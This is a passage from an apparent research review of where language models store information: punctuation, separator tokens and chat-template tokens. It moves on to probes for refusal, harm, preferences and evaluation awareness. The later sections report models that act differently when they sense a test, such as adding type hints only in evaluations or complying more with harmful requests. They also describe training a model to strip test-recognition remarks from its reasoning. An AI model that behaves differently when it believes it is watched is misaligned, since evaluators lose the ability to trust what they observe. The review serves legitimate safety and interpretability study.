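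| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no punctuation | MMLU, GPT-4o's choice | BABILong, original | BABILong, no punctuation | BABILong, GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 30.8 |

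Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy by about one point on MMLU and three to five points on BABILong. The larger loss on long inputs would be expected if punctuation stores context. But text without punctuation is unusual and no longer shows where sentences end. Either problem could lower accuracy even if the deleted tokens stored nothing.

The GPT-4o condition controls for changes in meaning but not for unusual text. Its results are also hard to explain as a loss of stored context, because deleting more tokens should then have lowered the score more. On BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 30.8% after GPT-4o's selective deletions and 32.2% after the deletion of all punctuation and function words.

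A cleaner method is to change the vectors without changing the text. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, did this layer by layer in GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They fine-tuned all three on short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", which could be answered true, false or unknown.

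One study tested whether punctuation was necessary at a layer by setting the vectors at all full stops and the question mark to zero. It tested whether punctuation was sufficient by keeping only those vectors and zeroing the rest. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's, although it was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers.

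The GPT-2 result is weaker than it sounds. The five layers are the last five, where the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. In the example puzzle, the question mark is the last token, where the model produces its answer, so it would be necessary and sufficient whether or not punctuation stores anything. Full stops were necessary only in the first five layers, and weren't sufficient there.

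Zeroing is also a crude method, as the experiments on image registers showed. When the researchers zeroed the full stops in one of GPT-2's layers but kept the question mark, accuracy was high if few other tokens remained. It fell as they restored more of the original vectors. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the reason, restoring correct information made the answers worse, so the test is a poor guide to how the model normally works.

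Their swapping experiment is more convincing. They ran a puzzle that began "Dave is nice." but replaced the vector at its first full stop with the one from "Ben is purple.", then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the swapped-in sentence about 60% of the time at layer 4, but only slightly over 20% at most other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. Swapping the vectors at the sentence's words instead worked well in early layers and stopped working at around the same depth. This is what we would expect if the words passed their content to the full stop and later positions soon read it from there.

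In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma's longer context window might explain this, but they list a window of 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and only 8,000 for Gemma. They also mention that Gemma was trained by distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one's outputs. The three models differ in many ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, the result shows that researchers can't assume a full stop matters in one model because it matters in another.

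### Keeping only the separators in memory

A language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) kept only the keys and values of the first few tokens, the most recent ones and the separators, which include commas, full stops and line breaks. Without retraining, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved almost as many school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark as before, using less than half the memory for keys and values.

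| Tokens kept, besides the first three | Memory used | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.8% |
| Last 256 and all separators | 47% | 77.2% |
| Last 380 | 48% | 70.9% |
| Last 256 and every fourth earlier token | 49% | 72.7% |
| Last 256 and every fifth earlier token | 46% | 70.4% |

MMLU accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.7% when the retained tokens included separators, and to 62.9% when they instead included the same number of evenly spaced tokens (every fourth one). Chen and colleagues conclude that the model compresses each segment of text into the separator that ends it.

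The accuracy figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. Some separators act as sinks, which a model can need even if they hold no information, and evenly spaced tokens may be poor substitutes for them. One could test this by keeping the separators but replacing their values with averages. If accuracy stayed high, the model would need the positions but not their contents.

It's also unclear how much information the separators had to store. Each GSM8K prompt contained eight worked examples before the problem to be solved. The sample problem that Chen and colleagues print is under 100 words, including its solution, so the current problem often fits within the last 256 tokens. The separators may mainly have preserved information from the examples, which show the model how to lay out an answer.

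Retrieving one specific fact from a long text is a harder test. Chen and colleagues report that their method usually succeeded, even though it discards the fact's own tokens. But for Llama-3-8B they kept full attention in the first two and last two layers, where the model could still read those tokens directly.

They also trained small models with the restricted attention from the start. These models have to store information about distant text at separators, so their performance shows that a transformer can learn to do this, but not that ordinary models do. The method keeps line breaks along with the other separators, so the benchmark results don't show the separate contribution of line breaks.

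### One segment or the whole input

Causal attention lets a full stop summarize either its own sentence or everything up to that point. The clearest causal results are about local summaries. In the stories about parties, the model had to keep John's feelings separate from Mark's, and its heads attended to the comma after the relevant person's preference. A single sentiment for the whole story, repeated at each comma, would not have distinguished the two. The truth experiment also concerned the statement just before the full stop, although other statements came earlier in the prompt.

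Most of the other experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities. McCoy and colleagues rebuilt a single sentence or list, and the first full stop in a logic puzzle has only one sentence before it. The *LLM-Microscope* score covers all the preceding text, but it doesn't separate recent words from distant ones. In *SepLLM*, each separator can attend to the previous 256 tokens and to all earlier separators, so information could pass from one separator to the next through the entire prompt.

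*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found that the last token isn't consistently the most informative position for reading sentiment in causal models. It should be the best position if models kept adding to a running summary of the whole input.

Suppose a long prompt begins with "This is a test." and continues with forty neutral sentences. If full stops hold only local summaries, only the first full stop would record that this is a test. A probe at the last full stop would miss it, even though the model could still retrieve it when writing the reply. If each full stop summarizes the whole input so far, the probe could find it at any of them. Researchers could distinguish these cases by changing only the first sentence and probing each later full stop. They could then test whether the reply depends on the full stops where the probe's output changes by swapping the vectors there between the two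 versions of the prompt, first one at a time and then together.

In real tests, a single sentence rarely reveals that the model is being tested. One paragraph may mention a fictional company, another may pose a suspiciously tidy dilemma, and a third may offer an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Each local summary would then hold only one of these clues, and the model would have to combine them at a later position. That position could be another full stop, an ordinary word or, in a chat prompt, one of the template tokens after the user's message, which can attend to all the earlier summaries.

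## Chat-template tokens as carriers of harm, preference and identity

The template tokens between the user's message and the reply are well placed to combine clues from a whole prompt. Unlike a full stop in the middle of a message, they come after the entire message, so causal attention gives them access to all of it. They are also the same in every conversation, so the model can learn to use them consistently. The reply starts right after them, and all of its tokens can attend to them.

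In Llama 3, this turn boundary has five tokens: a marker that closes the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the role name "assistant", a marker that closes the header and a double line break. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call these tokens the template region. The term leaves out the template tokens before the user's message, which can't hold any information about it.

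The model predicts the first word of the reply at the last boundary token, so that token's vector may vary with the message for that reason alone. The template normally fixes the token after each of the other four, so the model doesn't need information about the message to predict it.

### Harm at the end of the message, refusal after it

Most of the evidence comes from harmful requests, which chat models learn to refuse. A probe trained on refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones could therefore be detecting either harm or refusal. To tell the two apart, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

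They read the vectors at two positions, the last token of the user's message and the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they separately averaged the vectors for ordinary refusals and ordinary acceptances, then checked which group the exceptions resembled.

| Request | Closer group at the end of the message | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |
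| Harmless, but refused | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

So the vectors at the end of the message group by whether the message is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt group by what the model is about to do. Zhao and colleagues also examined the other boundary tokens and the last few tokens of the message, but only the message's final token showed the harm pattern in every model they tested.

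This is evidence against the idea that models mark a request as harmful at the turn boundary, but doesn't rule it out. Distance to a group's average depends on the whole vector, so if refusal accounts for most of the difference between vectors at the boundary, it could hide a smaller harm signal that a suitable probe would find.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the exceptions. The model may have accepted some harmful requests because it misclassified them as harmless, in which case the vector at the end of the prompt could still represent harm, but incorrectly. To test this, they used steering, which adds a direction to the model's vectors as it runs. They took a harmfulness direction from the end of the message and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Each direction made models refuse harmless requests.

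They then appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The two directions therefore seem to differ in meaning, not just in the positions they come from.

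### What the last position reads

Zhao and colleagues chose these positions after noticing that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the boundary tokens. As with deleted punctuation, the models may just be reacting to an unusual input. Leong and colleagues left the prompt intact and changed the vectors. They studied six Gemma, Llama and Mistral chat models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same number of tokens.

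First they measured attention from the last position. When the request was harmful, many heads shifted their attention from the message to the boundary tokens. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B attended to "tea" in a question about green tea, but to "assistant" when the request was harmful. This shift alone doesn't show that the head reads information about harm from "assistant". It might attend there by default when nothing in the message is relevant to it, as with an attention sink.

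Leong and colleagues therefore patched the values that the last position reads. They ran a harmful prompt and replaced the values at either the message tokens or the boundary tokens, excluding the last position, with those from the prompt's harmless partner. They measured the effect with a final-layer probe that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with 98.7% accuracy on average, using its output to estimate whether the model would comply.

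Replacing the boundary values in a few important heads moved the estimate substantially towards compliance. Replacing the message values had little effect, and in most models this effect remained much weaker than that of the boundary values even when the researchers patched many more heads.

So when these models decide whether to refuse, the last position gets most of the relevant information from the other boundary tokens, not from the words of the request. This is a clear case of later positions getting an input-specific property from template tokens. However, the method doesn't show where the model first detects harm, because information from the harmful message had already reached the boundary tokens when the researchers replaced the message's values, and the replacement didn't remove it.

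The two studies are consistent if the model detects harm by the end of the message and then uses that information at the boundary tokens to compute a decision to refuse. A later study, *HARC* (2026), also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and fine-tunes models to link them more closely across positions in both the prompt and the reply.

### The assistant header in the middle of a reply

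Probes can also detect harm at the assistant header, the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, when the header appears in an unusual place. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) inserted the header partway through replies and compared probes there with probes at the last ordinary token of the reply.

They collected 30,000 conversations for training and 3,000 for validation, about a third of them harmful. They cut each reply to 500 tokens and took vectors every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training and 60,000 validation examples. Logistic regression on the header's vectors identified harmful replies with more than 99.5% accuracy in models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss. Probes at the last ordinary token did worse at every layer.

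The difference grew as replies got longer. Zhang and colleagues plotted vectors from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B in two dimensions. Right after the prompt, the vectors for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. Further into the reply, they separated at the inserted "assistant" token but mixed more at the last ordinary token. Such plots can distort distances, so the probe accuracies are more reliable.

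Part of the header's advantage may come from its tokens always being the same, rather than from storage. The last ordinary token could be any word, and the differences between words add variation that a probe must ignore. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an inserted line break is also always the same but gave a weaker signal than the header tokens. The role name "assistant" often worked best, sometimes better than the final token of the header.

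The harmful and harmless conversations may also have differed in style, since they came from public collections with different purposes. This would affect both positions, though perhaps not equally. The probe flagged nearly all harmful replies from four other datasets, at lengths of up to 2,500 tokens, and almost never flagged ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems.

The header also changed behaviour. If a reply already contains harmful text, a chat model usually continues it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of such text. Inserting the header again raised the refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

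These results show that a model can gather evidence of harm from the preceding text at a header token. Ordinary replies have no header in the middle, so the results don't show that the model normally keeps this information at one. The evidence must have been available at earlier positions, perhaps spread over many of them or in a form that a linear probe can't easily detect. A researcher could insert a header to bring together information that the model stores elsewhere.

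### Preferences at the end-of-turn marker

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied how much a model prefers one task to another, which depends less on wording than harm does. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, let each model choose one to complete, and used the choices to calculate a preference score for each task. They then trained linear probes on prompts containing a single task to predict that task's score from the vector at the marker that closes the user's turn.

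The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores. In the second column, the probe predicted scores for a topic missing from its training data.

| Model | New tasks | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

Probes trained on embeddings from a separate text-embedding model, which represent what a task is about, did worse in both cases. So the end-of-turn vector seems to hold more than a description of the task.

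Gilg and colleagues chose the token position and layer for each model by testing probes on held-out data. The direction learned at the end-of-turn marker also works at other positions, including some in the reply, so the probe's success at that marker doesn't show that the model stores preferences specifically there.

The vectors also reflected instructions from earlier in the prompt. The researchers wrote replies to 500 harmful requests and to harmless versions of the same requests, then read the probe in the assistant's turn. Gemma's score was normally 4.52 points lower for the harmful version, but it was 1.15 points higher when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. The text-embedding probe received the same conversations, but its difference only shrank from −3.23 to −1.01.

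Adding just one sentence to the prompt, such as "you adore cheese", had a similar effect, raising the probe's score for tasks about cheese. Across many such sentences, changes in the score had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. A statement that the model is being tested could similarly change how later positions represent a task whose wording stays the same. These experiments show only that the vectors can reflect a statement in the prompt, not where the model stores that statement.

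To test whether the preference direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma. When the change was 6% of the average length of a vector at that layer, the model chose the first task in about 1% or 99% of the cases in which it answered, depending on the sign. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The direction also controlled choices when the model played other characters, moving the rate from about 5% to 95% on average.

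The same methods produced no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. A highly accurate probe can evidently find a direction that has little influence on behaviour, or that this kind of steering can't use.

The researchers steered at the words of the tasks, not at the turn boundary, so the results show that Gemma uses the direction somewhere, but not that it stores preferences at template tokens. More direct evidence comes from activation patching, which showed that the end-of-turn marker plays an important causal role in choices between tasks, mainly in the middle layers. Steering worked best at layer 23, well before layer 32, where the probe generalized best, so the layer with the best probe may not be the one that matters most for the choice.

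### Storing a fact or preparing the next word

The vectors at the turn boundary may hold only what the model needs to begin its answer. If so, a probe for harm at the last boundary token would detect that the model is about to say "Sorry", not a stored fact about the request.

For refusal at the last position, this explanation is quite convincing. Zhao and colleagues found that the vectors there follow the model's response rather than the harmfulness of the request. A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" in the steering test is not a true refusal, because a model that truly refuses would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by directly making the model produce refusal words. If so, the answer may have stayed "No" because the direction favours such words.

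Another result from Leong and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained probes for harm at all five boundary tokens in Llama-3-8B and applied them to harmful requests whose wording disguised their purpose. The signal at the last few tokens started low and rose sharply in the middle layers when the model went on to refuse, but rose only slightly when it went on to comply. However, the harmful and harmless requests used to train the probes also differed in whether the model usually refused them, so the probes may be detecting the coming refusal rather than harm.

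The sceptical explanation works less well for the earlier boundary tokens. Leong and colleagues did not patch values at the last position, so the change in the estimated response came from tokens whose next token is fixed. Those tokens could still hold an early plan for the reply, but they would be storing it for another position to read. The stored item might be a decision about the reply rather than the fact that led to it.

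When Zhang and colleagues inserted the header into harmful replies from a DeepSeek model, the model often failed to refuse, but the probe at the header detected harm in nearly every case. If the vector only prepared the next word, we would expect a weaker signal when that word was not a refusal. The result isn't conclusive, because a slight increase in the probability of refusing could be enough for the probe to detect without changing what the model writes.

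Gilg and colleagues provide a cleaner example at the end of the assistant's turn. They gave the models true and false statements as finished answers and read the preference probe at the marker that closes the turn. Scores for true and false statements differed there by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. They also differed clearly when the statement was in the user's message. The answer is complete by the closing marker, so the vector there can't be preparing its first word. This result doesn't show whether anything later uses the information.

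Leong and colleagues came close to testing whether the rest of a reply, after its first words, depends on the information stored at the boundary tokens. They replaced the values at these tokens in some of the attention heads throughout the reply, and the models complied with many more harmful requests. But the experiment did not keep the first words of the reply constant, and a reply that starts by agreeing is likely to continue that way.

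### Template tokens inside an image generator

Image generators avoid the problem of the next word because they don't produce words. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chat-template tokens in these models and traces in unusual detail how such tokens can acquire information they did not hold at the start.

A diffusion transformer turns random noise into a picture in several steps. It represents the picture as image tokens, which attend to each other and to the tokens of the user's prompt. In Qwen-Image, the main system in the study, the vectors for the prompt come from the last layer of a chat language model, which serves as the text encoder. That model uses a chat template, so the image generator also receives five template tokens after the prompt: an end-of-turn marker, a line break, a marker that opens a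 turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Inside the generator, the text tokens also attend to the image tokens.

Li and colleagues first measured attention on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short prompts such as "a photo of two ovens". Of the attention from image tokens to text, 76% went to the five template tokens. The prompts averaged about eight tokens of their own, and each template token received 6.4 times as much attention as each prompt token. The template's share depends heavily on prompt length. It fell to 29% on a benchmark with prompts ten times as long, although each template token still received about seven times as much attention as each prompt token.

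In another generator, FLUX.2, template tokens received 92% of the attention to text. The most attended token was often the word "that" in a fixed system prompt that precedes the user's prompt. If the text encoder uses causal attention, as language models normally do, this token enters the generator with the same vector for every picture. Heavy attention to template tokens is therefore not evidence that they arrive with information about the user's prompt.

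To find out what the tokens hold, the researchers intervened on the text encoder's output vectors and on the computation inside the image generator.

| Stage | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder's output | Use the template vectors from another prompt | Same object, with small changes elsewhere |
| Text encoder's output | Use template vectors averaged over 100 prompts | Usually almost the same picture |
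| Inside the generator | Stop template tokens from attending to the prompt | Object largely intact |
| Inside the generator | Stop template tokens from attending to the image | Object lost within the first two layers |
| Inside the generator | Use another prompt's queries, keys and values at the prompt tokens | Little change until nearly all layers are replaced |
| Inside the generator | Use another prompt's queries, keys and values at the template tokens | Drastic change after a fraction of the layers |

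Mean substitution, the averaging test, left the pictures from 40 new prompts with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means that an image model represents them identically. The mean similarity was lower (0.93) because the average template occasionally changed the number of objects or replaced the object entirely. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers used a standard setting that makes the generator follow the prompt more closely. So the template tokens do carry some information about the prompt, but the generator rarely needs it.

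Inside the generator, the template tokens become much more important. The masking experiments, in which Li and colleagues blocked attention over more and more layers, suggest the following route for a prompt such as "An apple":

1. In the first layer, the image tokens read from the prompt that the picture should show an apple.
2. In the second layer, the template tokens read this from the image tokens.
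3. In later layers, the image tokens attend to the template tokens, which helps to keep the object the same.

The timing supports the first two steps. Stopping the template tokens from attending to the image in the first layer alone had little effect, since the image tokens were still pure noise. Blocking this attention in the second layer as well destroyed the apple. Image tokens also attended very little to the template tokens at first. This attention reached half its later level only around layer 11 of 60 and peaked around layer 20. The template tokens thus appear to take in information about the object several layers before the image tokens read heavily from them, as expected if the template tokens store it.

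Li and colleagues also ran the generator on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attended most to the prompt, the banana didn't appear. When they started with the heads that attended least to it, the apple became a banana once they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads. Evidently, different heads attend to the prompt and determine the object. But they also copied the image tokens' queries, keys and values, so the experiment can't show that the template tokens carried the object's identity.

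The last row of the table gives more direct evidence, which limits the conclusion. Replacing the queries, keys and values at the template tokens destroyed the apple but never produced a banana. Instead, the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person, which is what the generator produces when the prompt is empty. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens, and particularly the image tokens, carry part of the object's identity. The template tokens help maintain the object but don't determine it on their own.

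Some of the damage may also occur because template tokens act as attention sinks here, and the generator may need them to behave normally whatever the object is. Blocking their attention to the image, or giving them values from a different run, could make their vectors abnormal and disrupt the whole picture. Li and colleagues used averages only at the text encoder's output. Replacing the template vectors with averages inside the generator, after the second layer, would show whether it needs information about the particular object or just typical vectors at those positions.

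A test by Li and colleagues gives mixed support to the idea that template tokens are central. They removed 288 of the model's 1,440 attention heads during the last 80% of the image-generation steps. Accuracy on GenEval fell from 76.1% to 75.5% when they removed the heads that attended most to the prompt, to 69.6% when they removed those that attended most to the template tokens, and to 51.3% when they removed random heads. This suggests that heads attending to the template tokens matter more than those attending to the prompt but less than the average head, at least after the early steps have determined what the image will show.

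The route through the image has no exact counterpart in a chat model, because causal attention prevents a template token from attending to later tokens. But a chat model's boundary tokens can take in information from the message in early layers and pass it on in later ones, as they seem to do with refusal. The choice of layer also matters. In the generator, the template vectors showed little sign of their later role at the input to the first layer, so testing them only there would have missed it.

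## What evaluation-awareness probes find at different positions

Researchers have decoded harm and preferences at the turn boundary with high accuracy, but probes for evaluation awareness give lower and less consistent scores there. Most studies probe a single kind of position or average over all positions, so they can't show where a model holds the information. Two studies that compare positions directly reach opposite results. One gets its best scores from the model's reasoning and its worst from the last token of the prompt, while the other gets its best scores just before the reasoning starts.

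### Averages over the whole prompt

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" Each question appeared once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", labelled (A) or (B). They averaged the vectors at the answer letter separately for "Yes" and "No", then took the difference. "Yes" and "No" were option A equally often, so the effect of the letter itself should cancel out.

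To score a new prompt, they projected the vector at every token onto this direction and averaged the results. On prompts from a public dataset about situational awareness, the AUROC for telling tests from deployment was 0.816 at layer 23. A probe trained on part of that dataset reached 0.829. Both figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best of 80 layers by AUROC. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598.

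A direction learned at an answer letter therefore also works on ordinary prompts, but the average doesn't show which tokens produce the score. Some of it probably comes from content words. When Nguyen and colleagues coloured tokens by their scores, real users' mathematics questions scored like tests.

An average over all tokens can also turn a constant sink into a measure of length. The BOS token's vector is the same for every prompt, but it can be extremely long. If its projection onto the probe direction is $c$, and the other tokens in a prompt of $T$ tokens have an average projection of $\bar s$, the score is

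$$s = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\bar s .$$

With $c = 100$, the BOS token adds 2 to the score of a 50-token prompt and 0.5 to the score of a 200-token prompt. Length was a poor predictor in the dataset above, so this effect can't explain the 0.816. Length could matter more in datasets where tests are much longer or shorter than ordinary requests.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used the same questions and the same averaging in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that probe scores rise with model size along a power law, but the evidence for a power law is weak. They measured how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe that ranks prompts backwards counts as a success, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. They also left out the Qwen models, whose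 scores didn't rise with size.

In one of their side experiments, GPT-OSS-20B had a substantially higher peak score with its default chat template than with two alternatives. Part of the signal could be at the default template's tokens, or an unfamiliar template could disturb the vectors at all the tokens after it. An average over the prompt can't distinguish these two explanations.

### The model's own words

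*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) looks for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. In each pair, one version names a plausible website and the other names an obviously invented one, for instance with "mock" in its address. It tests QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and a DeepSeek model of similar size on these requests.

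A second model then marked passages in which the reasoning suggested that the user might be running a test. In reasoning with no such remarks, it marked passages that dealt only with the task. The probe used the average of the vectors in each passage to classify it as one kind or the other, and was right 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In QwQ-32B, Abdelnabi and Salem also tried other positions:

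| Position read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 71% |
| Marker that closes the reasoning | 85% |
| Last token of the marked passage | 92% |
| Average over the marked passage | 95% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because they come from passages where the model has already put its awareness into writing, with phrases such as "the user is testing". A probe can succeed on these passages by recognizing the words.

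The marker that closes the reasoning is more interesting because its token is the same every time. Its vector evidently varies with whether the model has mentioned a test, perhaps many sentences earlier. The vector could instead reflect what the model is about to do, as the last boundary token's does for refusal. QwQ carried out the harmful task in 16% of the cases with awareness and 39% of those without. A classifier that labeled a case "aware" whenever the model didn't carry out the task would be right about 61% of the time. The coming action therefore explains at most part of the 85%, unless finer details of the answer also differ between the groups.

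At the last token of the prompt, the model hasn't written anything yet, so the probe's 71% score measures how well it predicts what the model will write. Invented websites in the prompts explain part of this score. Of the requests that led to awareness, 57% named an invented website, compared with 39% of the others, so guessing from the website alone would score about 59%. The topic of the request could account for some of the rest.

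Abdelnabi and Salem then edited the models' weights along the probe's direction. In QwQ, an edit with one sign raised the share of reasoning traces that mentioned a test from 18% to 58%, and an edit with the opposite sign lowered it to 1%. The effect on harmful behaviour was less consistent. In Qwen3, compliance with realistic harmful requests rose from 20% to 42% when the edit reduced awareness, and rose slightly, to 22%, when the edit increased it.

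### Framing sentences and generated code

Hua and colleagues took their direction from the vectors at the colon that ends every sentence in their 16 framing pairs. Donnelly and colleagues used the same position when they rebuilt the probe. The colon can attend to the entire sentence, so the vector there is a local summary of the kind that earlier studies found for sentiment and truth.

Hua and colleagues used this direction mainly for steering. They trained a version of Nemotron-49B to add type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a function handles) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering towards deployment reduced its use of type hints. This shows that the direction can influence the model, but it doesn't show that the model stores whether it is being evaluated at colons.

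Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used similar models to study evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in the text. They resampled parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained, then compared how often the models wrote type hints. In the main model, built on Nemotron, type hints were still 7 percentage points more common in evaluations. In a smaller model, built on Qwen3.5, the difference was 65 points. Linear probes trained on prompts unrelated to code scored 0.81 and 0.71 on response tokens.

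The response tokens include the type hints, so a probe might partly detect the behaviour itself. Checking only for type hints would distinguish evaluation from deployment with an AUROC of $0.5 + g/2$, where $g$ is the difference in how often type hints occur in the two settings. This gives about 0.54 for the Nemotron model and 0.83 for the Qwen model. If the reported scores measure the same distinction, the Nemotron probe must use something other than type hints, and the Qwen probe does worse than checking for type hints would.

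The table compares these studies with the two that follow.

| Study | Models | Training contrast | Position read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | "Yes" or "No" to being under evaluation | average over the prompt | AUROC 0.82 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 15 models from four families | the same | average over the prompt | higher in larger models |
| Abdelnabi and Salem | three reasoning models | reasoning that does or doesn't mention a test | average over a passage of reasoning | accuracy 93–95% |
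| Hua and colleagues | Nemotron-49B | 16 pairs of framing sentences | colon that ends the sentence | used for steering |
| Montoya and colleagues | models built on Nemotron and Qwen3.5 | evaluation or deployment, without code | tokens of the response | AUROC 0.81 and 0.71 |
| Heidari and colleagues | six models | the same 16 pairs | last token of the prompt | AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer |
| Donnelly and colleagues | model built on Qwen3.5-27B | ten probes with various contrasts | 11 positions | median AUROC 0.66 at the assistant header |

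The scores are not directly comparable. Most of these studies use a probe to separate tests from ordinary requests, which usually also differ in format and subject. Donnelly and colleagues take on the much harder task of identifying which prompts within a single dataset the model recognized as tests.

### Six models at the last prompt token

Heidari and colleagues applied the direction from the 16 pairs to the last token of each prompt, after the chat template. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. All six models had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Some layers, especially in the Olmo models, scored below chance.

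Nemotron-49B behaved differently from the other five models. At the last token, its AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers, then fell to near chance and stayed there. Averaging the probe score over all tokens instead gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onwards. An AUROC of 0.3 separates the two groups as well as 0.7 does, but in the wrong direction, so the MASK prompts tended to look more like real use than the real conversations did.

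Heidari and colleagues tentatively suggest that Nemotron's training spreads the signal over many prompt tokens rather than gathering it at the last one. A model could work this way if it kept clues in local summaries and retrieved them when needed. This would explain why averaging helps, but not why the sign is wrong.

The last token might also hold the fact in a form that this probe can't detect. The 16 pairs state outright whether the model faces an evaluator, whereas a MASK prompt at most implies it. Steering worked in Hua and colleagues' version of Nemotron, so directions of this kind do affect such a model at some positions. A probe trained on benchmark prompts at the last token would help settle this.

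The average may instead just reflect vocabulary, since it includes every content word, and MASK and WildChat differ in topic and style. The reversed sign makes this more likely. A representation of being tested should point the same way on all three benchmarks, but the separation on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which were used to set the decision threshold, ran opposite to the separation on MASK.

Prompt length could produce the same reversal through the BOS token. TruthfulQA questions are usually a single sentence, while MASK prompts tend to describe a whole situation. If TruthfulQA prompts are shorter than typical WildChat prompts and MASK prompts are longer, the $c/T$ term would push their scores in opposite directions. Leaving the BOS token out of the average would test this.

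The probes' success at the last token in early layers is also weak evidence of awareness. After one or two layers, that token's vector contains little more than a mixture of information about the preceding words, which may be enough to tell one dataset from another.

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe could predict which MASK prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between the probe's score and a judge's rating of the text never exceeded 0.19. Applying the probe to the last token of the response didn't help, although the text was complete by then.

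These correlations are low partly because the models rarely mentioned a test. In Qwen3-32B, about 5% of responses received a rating above zero, so even a probe that ranked all of these above the rest would have a rank correlation of only about 0.39. The observed peak of 0.19 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.74. But the best random direction reached a correlation of 0.13, or an AUROC of roughly 0.67, so the probe's advantage is still small.

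### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

To label when a model recognizes a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. A prompt's source can't provide this label, because the model may not recognize a benchmark prompt as a test.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models follow this rule. The model then applied the rule, especially when a system prompt identified it as an X100 model. But it also discussed the rule at length, and the section sign appeared in the reasoning of 56% of its runs. The researchers used another model to edit such remarks out of the reasoning, then trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the edited versions.

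Remarks that a prompt looks like a test question appear in the final model's reasoning in 3.4% of cases, compared with 10.1% for the original model. Remarks that the user intends to test it fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The final model still produces the marker, so researchers can compare prompts that led to it with prompts that did not.

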